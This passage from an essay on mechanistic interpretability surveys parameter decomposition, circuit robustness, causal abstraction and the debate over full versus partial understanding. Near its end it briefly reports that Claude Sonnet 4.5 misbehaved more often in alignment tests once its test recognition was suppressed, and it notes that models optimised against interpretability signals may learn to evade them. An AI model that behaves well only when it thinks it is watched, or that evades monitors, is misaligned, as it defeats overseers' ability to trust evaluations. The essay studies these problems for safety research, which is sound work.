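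The ranges cover every possible mix of attention and MLP subcomponents. At a single position, the model needs only 1 to 3% as many numbers as the matrices contain. But different positions need different subcomponents, and the full set is about as large as the weights it replaces.

Some layers shrink, but not all. In the second layer, the 386 attention subcomponents and 462 MLP subcomponents in use hold 2.4 million numbers, about a third as many as the layer's matrices. The first layer has 3,709 subcomponents in use. At most 3,072 of these can be in its attention matrices, so at least 637 must be in the MLP. The 3,709 subcomponents therefore hold at least 7.2 million numbers, slightly more than the layer's matrices.

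The total also depends on which subcomponents count as in use. The figure of 9,972 includes every subcomponent whose average importance is above one in a million. In a separate test that counted only those active at least once per million tokens, there were 6,500 to 7,000, which would hold 10 to 27 million numbers. That might be a modest saving, but it comes from leaving out the rarest activity, which could include the behaviour a safety researcher is looking for.

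The per-input description also depends on a model that predicts which subcomponents matter. In VPD, this predictor is a single transformer that takes activations from every layer of the language model as input. Its published dimensions imply around 540 million weights, eight times as many as the language model has. The original network runs without the predictor, which can be discarded once it has identified the important subcomponents for a text. But because the predictor is so large, the rule for choosing 205 of the 9,972 subcomponents has no short description so far.

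Bushnaq and colleagues also have a method for merging subcomponents that tend to be important together into larger components. It minimizes another two-part score, which rises each time a component is important by the number of bits needed to name it plus an amount proportional to the number of subcomponents it contains. Merging leaves fewer components to name but makes them larger. One merged component responds to opening angle brackets and spans two attention layers. The researchers rarely used merged components because single subcomponents were usually clear enough, so it is unknown how much merging could shorten the whole description.

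### Comparison with transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues also trained transcoders on the same model, then replaced all four MLP layers with each method's version. With the usual training objectives, VPD raised the loss less than transcoders did for the same number of active parts. This held whether the researchers counted parts per matrix, parts per layer or the numbers those parts contain.

This comparison favours VPD because VPD learns to reproduce the model's final output, whereas transcoders normally learn to reproduce each layer's activations. When the researchers trained transcoders on the final output too, the best ones did better than VPD, raising the loss by 0.18 compared with VPD's 0.32 to 0.42.

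But these transcoders worked well only under the conditions they were trained in. Some were trained with every layer receiving the original model's activations, and the loss rose by 2.9 to 3.5 when they instead received activations containing errors from earlier transcoders. Transcoders trained on activations with such errors also failed when the conditions changed. VPD's results stayed about the same in every test. Its training included many kinds of partial ablation, so the tests differed less from its training conditions, but working under varied ablations is also part of the method's purpose.

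VPD also seems to avoid feature splitting. Across four runs in which the maximum number of subcomponents grew eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, whereas the number of transcoder features in use grew almost in proportion to the maximum. In a small per-layer transcoder, 57% of features had more than one close match in a larger one, compared with 2.7% of subcomponents when the smallest VPD run was matched against the largest. This is good evidence that the number of subcomponents depends on the model and not just on a setting the researcher picks.

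### Fourteen subcomponents or 158

Given the text "< u , v", the model gives ">" a probability of 0.547 of coming next. Bushnaq and colleagues ran two searches for the subcomponents behind this prediction. The lenient search produced a graph of 14 subcomponents that gives the right answer when all the others are off. The strict search produced a graph of 158, which also had to give the right answer under random masks and when an adversary could switch the other subcomponents back on, fully or partly.

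In the small graph, a subcomponent in the third layer's attention picks up the opening bracket, and two others write this information at the position of "v". Subcomponents in the MLPs of the last two layers then raise the probability of ">". Removing the two MLP subcomponents with the largest direct effect on ">" from the original model cuts the probability of ">" to 0.046. The model then tends to predict other closing symbols, which suggests that it still represents that something is open but not what.

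But the small graph fails completely once the adversary can interfere. In the larger graph, the second layer's attention also moves information about the bracket to "v". The third layer then appears to use this information to look back for an opening bracket, so the two layers work partly in sequence.

When the researchers removed the second layer's attention outputs at "v" from the original model, the probability of ">" fell from 0.547 to 0.015. But the probability stayed close to 1 when they removed the same outputs from the 158-subcomponent graph with everything outside it turned off. These subcomponents would therefore have looked useless under a lenient test, even though the original model can hardly make the prediction without them.

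The same thing happened with "The princess lost her crown", where the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Six subcomponents alone raised this to 0.895. One path carries the information that a princess is female, and another responds to the verb "lost". But with the adversary active, the probability fell below 0.0005. The six subcomponents favour "her" but don't suppress the computations that favour other words, which explains both the drop and why they seem to do better than the full model. Even in the strict graph, which has 150 subcomponents, the adversary lowered the probability to 0.443.

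Bushnaq and colleagues think this casts some doubt on subnetworks that other researchers have found without adversarial tests. The pruning experiments that produced a circuit for a nonsense task also give reason for doubt. The strict graphs are probably closer to what the model does, but 158 nodes is a lot to read for one closing bracket in a four-layer model. The researchers describe what many of these nodes do but could not make sense of some.

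### A map of influence

A graph of this kind is an attribution graph, and nobody can calculate the model's output from it without the model. So even a perfectly robust one would not be the short computational graph that Rimsky had in mind.

An attribution graph records only what happened on one input, while a computational graph would state the rule that covers different inputs. Suppose two subcomponents feed a neuron that adds their signals and replaces a negative total with zero. If the signals are 3 and −2, the neuron outputs 1, and the attribution graph would give the two edges strengths of 3 and −2. If the signals are 1 and −2, the output and the slope are both 0, so both edges vanish, although the second signal is the reason the neuron is off.

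Bushnaq and colleagues have begun to study how subcomponents interact inside neurons. Their early results suggest that the interactions are simpler than they could have been, but they call this far from definitive. The complexity of these interactions matters a great deal for description length, because even a short list of subcomponents could interact in complicated ways. There is no agreed measure of how simple a computation is, so the method counts rank-one pieces and how often each is important. Its inventors have no reason to think that these counts are the best substitutes.

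### Changing the model by hand

If a subcomponent is a working part of the model, changing it should have a predictable effect. Bushnaq and colleagues chose one that is important at the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)". To make the model complete emoticons as surprised faces, they kept the direction the subcomponent reads and replaced the direction it writes with one that favours the letter "o". The edit worked, though it also had some effect on other predictions.

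They compared it with LoRA, a common fine-tuning technique that trains a small correction to a weight matrix. The LoRA versions learned to predict "o" in the same places while changing as little else as possible.

| Method | Side effects within 20 tokens of an emoticon | Side effects across all text |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA with 10 training examples | Smaller than the manual edit's | Larger than the manual edit's |
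| LoRA with 947 training examples | Smaller than the manual edit's | Smaller than the manual edit's |

So ordinary fine-tuning works better when there are enough examples. But the manual edit needed no training examples of the new behaviour, and the researchers made it with the first technique they tried. They say they chose emoticons because a few of the model's subcomponents seem to handle only those, so the edit is good evidence about one subcomponent but weak evidence about the other 9,971.

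*Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, a later hackathon project, used the same decomposition for fine-tuning. Performance improved immediately when training changed only the one subcomponent whose description mentioned German exclusively.

### Larger models

In a post of 5 May 2026, narrated on the podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular), the inventors of VPD called it "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". A rival group's results from September are less encouraging. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) applied VPD and their own method to one matrix in each of three larger models.

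One test gives a language model four passages on which the same subcomponent is active and a fifth on which a different one is active. The model has to pick the odd one out. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

| Model | VPD | Cao and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 37% | 68% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 20% | 62% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 22% | 57% |

On the two larger models, VPD's subcomponents looked no more coherent than chance. Removing the subcomponents with the strongest estimated effect on a chosen feature was no more precise than removing random ones. On Qwen, removing subcomponents from the rival method was 6.7 times as precise as removing random ones when the target was a single feature.

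A competitor did these runs, and the method needs a lot of tuning. On the 67-million-parameter model, Bushnaq and colleagues had found VPD's subcomponents about as coherent as ordinary transcoder features when they ignored importances below 0.1. Cao and colleagues tried the same filter on the larger models, and the scores stayed near chance. Poor settings may explain the result, but nobody has yet published a success with VPD at this scale.

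Their own method ties each subcomponent to one feature of the model's activations, turning it on when the feature is active and off otherwise. The active subcomponents are trained to reproduce the output of the matrix they came from. The learning signal therefore comes directly from that matrix instead of passing back through all the later layers, which may be why the method works better on deep models.

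The method drops two of VPD's requirements: that the subcomponents add up to the original weights, and that the unimportant ones be removable in any combination. Cao and colleagues found that these requirements had mixed or harmful effects on the scores they used. But those scores measure how readable the subcomponents are and how precisely one can edit the model with them, and a lookup table with sensible labels might also score well on readability. Without the requirements, we have less reason to believe that the subcomponents are the model's own parts. In fact, Cao and colleagues show that a transcoder is a special case of their framework.

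There is some direct evidence that the subcomponents matter. It comes from decomposing all 72 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 Small and studying how the model completes sentences in which one of two names appears twice and the answer is the other name. Researchers had already identified the attention heads that do this. The decomposition recovered several of their known roles, and removing one pair of subcomponents from the weights largely suppressed the attention pattern that one of these heads is known for.

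This decomposition has 442,368 subcomponents. At GPT-2's dimensions they hold about a billion numbers, twelve times as many as the matrices they describe.

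## Is there one right description, and must it be complete?

Researchers have described GPT-2 Small in terms of attention heads, sparse features and subcomponents, and each description passes some tests. These could be different views of one mechanism, or rival accounts that the tests are too weak to tell apart. The clearest evidence comes from networks so small that researchers can list the possible explanations.

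### Forty-five thousand explanations of one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network had two layers of three neurons each between its inputs and its output. They looked for explanations in two ways.

In one search, which began with the wiring, the team ran every possible circuit in the network on its own and kept those that got every XOR answer right. They then tried to label each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, whose values matched the neuron's activations. They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 536 consistent sets of labels each, or about 45,500 explanations in total.

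The other search began with the algorithm. There are many ways to build XOR from simpler gates, and the team picked two. For each, they looked for groups of neurons that could represent its intermediate steps, and tested every candidate by intervening on the network. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for both algorithms.

Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if the two use different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. By that standard, most of the explanations conflict. Some of the conflicts are probably minor, since two circuits can differ by one useless connection. The tests were also fairly easy to pass, because XOR has only four possible inputs.

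Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of explanations from the first search from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one explanation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates. A language model has far more to learn, so fewer explanations may fit it, but nobody can list them to check.

### When any algorithm fits any network

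The tests in the second search come from a theory called causal abstraction. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if its steps can be mapped to parts of the network so that changing a step has the same effect on the answer as changing the corresponding part.

For example, suppose a network receives two pairs of items and has to determine whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the items match in both pairs or in neither. One possible algorithm first computes whether the left pair matches. We can test whether the network uses this algorithm.

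1. Run the network on an input where only the left pair matches. The correct answer is "no".
2. Run it on another input where the left pair doesn't match, and record the activations that supposedly represent this step.
3. Insert those activations into the first run. According to the algorithm, neither pair now matches, so the answer should change to "yes".

The share of such swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree is the interchange intervention accuracy.

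Whether an algorithm matches a network depends on which mappings between them the researcher allows. Most researchers allow only linear ones, which represent each step of the algorithm by a set of directions in the activations. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that without this limit, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves it, under fairly mild assumptions. The main ones are that, in every layer, the activations still identify the input and each possible answer results from some setting of them.

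If the activations identify the input, a complicated enough mapping can calculate any step of any algorithm from them, whether or not the network uses that step. A swap usually produces a combination of steps that no ordinary input produces, but the mapping can translate it into activations that make the network give the answer the algorithm predicts. The match is then perfect because the mapping contains the algorithm. If the assumptions hold, one could match a network that does modular addition by rotation to the midpoint method, and the test would not reveal the mistake.

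Sutter and colleagues showed that this also happens in practice. They tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on sentences where the model has to choose between two names. Only the two larger models learned the task. But with a flexible mapping, a simple algorithm for the task perfectly matched randomly initialized copies of all the models.

The match failed when the test sentences used names that were not in the data used to fit the mapping. This is a useful warning sign, like the failure of pruned circuits on sentences with two names of the same gender. Linear mappings did better. Their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's during training, but it was sometimes higher, so even a linear mapping may do part of the task.

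Requiring linear mappings seems a reasonable default for language models. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model representing a causal variable non-linearly, although researchers have found such cases in smaller networks. But if a language model did represent a variable non-linearly, a linear search could miss it. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complicated a mapping to allow.

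### Circuits that change with the examples

In a language model, researchers can at least measure how much a circuit changes when they repeat the search for it. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) does this for GPT-2 Small and two one-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2. The tasks were choosing the right name, making a verb agree with its subject, and naming a later year than the one in the prompt.

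They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of edges they share divided by the number in either. Two circuits of 100 edges each that share 72 score 72/128, or 0.56.

| What changed between searches | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| Random resampling of the same examples | 0.56 |
| New examples of the same kind | 0.79 |
| Reworded prompts | 0.80 |

Changing the settings of the search could have a much larger effect. On the year task in one Llama model, two settings gave circuits of 28 and 10 edges that shared only three edges. Each circuit disagreed with the full model on about a fifth of the inputs, so accuracy is no reason to prefer either. The lowest overlap, 0.07, was on the name task, but this is weaker evidence because the circuits there disagreed with the model on about 70% of inputs, and there is no particular reason to expect two circuits that don't work to share many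 edges.

Some of the variation comes from the model itself. In GPT-2 Small, the exact effect of a single edge varied across inputs, often with a standard deviation about half the average. The faster estimates that researchers normally use added so much noise that the standard deviation often exceeded the average. Méloux and colleagues point out that unstable circuits do not prove that several circuits are equally correct, because more examples or better estimates might make the searches converge.

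A circuit can also change because the model treats different inputs differently. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, measured how much each edge in Gemma-2-2B mattered for adding numbers of one to eight digits. The sums fell into about five families, depending largely on which number was longer. Swapping a long number and a short one could change the model's accuracy by more than 20%, even though the sum is the same. If the model uses different circuits for these sums, even a perfect search for a single "addition circuit" will give results that depend on the examples.

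### Certifying that a circuit is stable

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to guarantee that small changes to the examples leave a circuit's parts in place. The technique works with any existing search method.

1. Make 1,000 copies of the set of examples, deleting each example from each copy with a fixed probability, such as 60%.
2. Search for a circuit in every copy.
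3. Keep the components that appear in more than 95% of the circuits, and drop the rest.

Suppose someone replaces one example. This can affect only the copies that kept it, which are 40% of the total on average. A component that the search chose in 95% of copies would still appear in at least 55%, so the majority vote stays the same. In general, if p is the deletion probability and τ is the share of copies required, the guarantee covers r changes when

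pʳ ≥ 1.5 − τ

With τ at 95%, covering five changes requires deleting about 89% of the examples from each copy, so the set of examples must be large. The guarantee has a 0.1% chance of being wrong because it relies on random samples.

On three tasks in GPT-2 Small, the certified circuits also had 38 to 75% fewer edges than the ordinary circuits and were just as accurate on familiar kinds of prompt. This suggests that many edges in ordinary circuits are there only because of the particular examples used to find the circuits.

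The results for image classifiers look more impressive but are harder to interpret. On one set of difficult photographs, the certified circuits were right 94% of the time and the full network 7%, but a faithful description of the network should make the same mistakes. The researchers also tested each circuit only on pictures of its own class, so a "crocodile" circuit that answered "crocodile" for every picture would score 100%.

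The guarantee also applies only to one search method with fixed settings. Two methods could each produce a certified circuit, and those circuits could give different explanations of how the model works.

### Choosing between explanations

A two-neuron network shows how further requirements can narrow the choice. The first neuron computes ReLU(x + y) and the second ReLU(x + y − 1). The output is the first minus twice the second, which gives XOR when each input is 0 or 1.

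| Inputs | First neuron | Second neuron | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 1, in either order | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

At least four explanations fit this table:

- **Gates:** the first neuron computes "x or y", the second computes "x and y", and the output is true when only the first is.
- **Ready answer:** the first neuron already holds the answer, if we read 1 as true and both 0 and 2 as false.
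- **Two cases:** the neurons check for "x without y" and "y without x".
- **Total:** the network adds the inputs, and the output rises to 1 when the total is 1, then falls at the same rate.

We could limit the mapping to one cut-off per neuron, with values above it meaning true. This rules out the ready answer, which needs two cut-offs and leaves the hard part of XOR to the mapping. The two-case explanation fails under any mapping from these neurons, because when exactly one input is 1, the neurons' values don't depend on which input it is.

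A new input distinguishes the other two explanations. If x is 2 and y is 0, the neurons' values are 2 and 1, and the output is 0. The total explanation predicts this, but the gate explanation predicts 1 if any positive number counts as true. We could keep the gate explanation by listing 2 and 0 as an exception, but 3 and 0 would need another, because the output there is −1. Each exception makes the description longer, while "1 − |x+y−1|" is correct for every total of zero or more.

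Still, no single description is best for every purpose. If the inputs are always 0 or 1, the gate explanation is as accurate as the formula and perhaps easier to read. Which one is shorter depends on whether the code's basic operations are logic gates or arithmetic. The network never calculates an absolute value, so "the first neuron minus twice the second" is closer to its internal steps than the formula is. Méloux and colleagues likewise found that simplicity was not enough to select one explanation of the larger XOR network.

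Having several explanations does little harm if they agree on every input that matters. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe different quantities but predict the same results. Confusing the gate and total explanations is riskier, because they agree on all four familiar inputs but disagree on the first unfamiliar one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that how well an explanation fits a model is well defined. If so, researchers can rank explanations by faithfulness even when several tie for the top rank.

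### The case for complete understanding

People also disagree about how much of a network a description has to cover. Leo Gao, first author of OpenAI's work on sparse transformers, argued in his late 2025 essay *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that the field should still aim to understand networks fully. The essay gives his own view, not OpenAI's.

Gao thinks looking at a model's mechanisms can settle questions that its behaviour cannot, such as whether it is scheming. He compares this to using a debugger on a program instead of printing a few values and guessing. He also expects that a safety method is more likely to keep working on future models, or that we will at least have some warning before it fails, if we know why it works.

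Gao's main evidence of progress is that circuits have become simpler. A 2022 explanation of how GPT-2 completes sentences with the right name used more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, and left out the MLPs. His team's sparse transformers do tasks of roughly similar difficulty with about six channels and neurons. Gao concedes that the comparison is not quite fair, because his team trained new models to be readable, while the earlier researchers explained an existing one.

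He also concedes that every existing method scores zero on the strongest tests he and his colleagues can devise, so the field has to measure progress with weaker ones. He says full understanding "might not even be possible", but he considers the potential benefit large enough to justify the attempt. A nearer goal is a fully readable model at the level of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model. Researchers might learn from that model how to build a readable GPT-2.

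One commenter on the essay argued that full understanding is impossible because a large model contains more detail than anyone can hold in mind. A modular graph might solve that problem, since people could read one part at a time. It is harder to answer the commenter's second point, that being certain about even one question requires showing that nothing elsewhere in the model invalidates the answer. The closing-bracket graph, for example, had to grow more than tenfold to withstand an adversary.

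### The case for partial understanding

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind announced that its interpretability team had given up the goal of complete reverse engineering. In the 1 December 2025 talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) described the new aim as solving concrete tasks that stand in for later safety problems.

The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which it found useful for discovering unexpected things inside models. But they did not generally make classifiers more reliable on unfamiliar data, as the team had predicted, and their reconstruction error showed no sign of going away. Other obstacles include self-repair, in which some parts of a model compensate when researchers remove others, and the growing use of models that call tools and work through many steps. The team saw no sign that inherently readable models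 would become cheap enough for the largest systems.

Its leading example of the new approach comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 appeared to misbehave in 0% of the company's alignment tests, partly because it had become better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction in its activations associated with this recognition, the rate rose to about 8%. They found the direction using a single pair of contrasting prompts, and they had only a very incomplete understanding of the model.

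This is a strong argument that partial understanding can be useful. It has less bearing on whether complete understanding is possible, and Google DeepMind doesn't claim otherwise. The team calls complete reverse engineering "one bet among several" and argues that an additional researcher would probably do more good working on practical tasks.

An Alignment Forum commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that this way of choosing projects steers people away from deep science, since Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how people would use their theories. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work. A commenter on Gao's essay raised the safety concern that optimising a model against a signal from a partial method rewards the model for evading that signal. Fuller understanding may be harder to evade, though nobody has demonstrated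 this.

### The case against short mechanistic accounts

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott are more sceptical in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They argue that AI models are complex systems, in which countless weak connections produce behaviour that can't be traced to a few parts. They think AI researchers should start from large-scale patterns of activity, just as meteorologists predict the weather without following molecules.

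They also doubt that anyone could explain a model that takes up terabytes in about a paragraph. If someone could, they say, it might mean the model was far larger than it needed to be. This is a persuasive argument against a one-paragraph summary, but Rimsky's claim allows a very long graph, provided people can read its parts separately. And some networks, such as the one for addition modulo 113, really are far larger than they need to be.

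Their stronger argument is that compression loses edge cases, where the risks often are. But their alternative, a summary of large-scale patterns, also omits rare cases, and perhaps more of them.

Hendrycks and Hiscott add that more than a decade of research has produced almost no returns. Christopher Potts disputes this in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. His examples include a 2013 method for explaining image classifiers, which its inventors used to build a better classifier, and the discovery of induction heads, which led to better designs for another kind of language model. These benefits came from partial understanding, so they support Google DeepMind's position at least as well as Gao's.

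All three statements date from 2025, and the evidence from 2026 does not clearly favor any of them. Parameter decomposition of a small language model is progress toward Gao's goal, but the method has done poorly in adversarial tests and on larger models.

### Facts and acceptable losses

Several of these disagreements are about facts. Google DeepMind doubts that the errors of learned features will disappear or that readable models will come to need little compute, and later experiments could prove it wrong on either point. Researchers can also test whether large-scale patterns predict rare failures better than circuits do by having both sides predict the same model's failures before anyone looks for them.

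A separate question is how much lost accuracy is acceptable. Google DeepMind asks what it means for an error to be lower but still not zero, and proposes judging methods by how well they work on practical tasks instead. Gao wants increasingly strict tests of whether an explanation matches the model. Hendrycks and Hiscott also set a high standard, because they think an explanation that misses edge cases is much less useful for safety, but they don't expect mechanistic research to meet that standard.

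If a model receives a billion requests a day, a description that matches it on 99.9% of them is wrong about a million. Someone studying a tendency that appears in 8% of tests can probably ignore those errors, but they matter when trying to rule out a behaviour that occurs once in ten million requests, because all 100 of the day's cases could be among the million.
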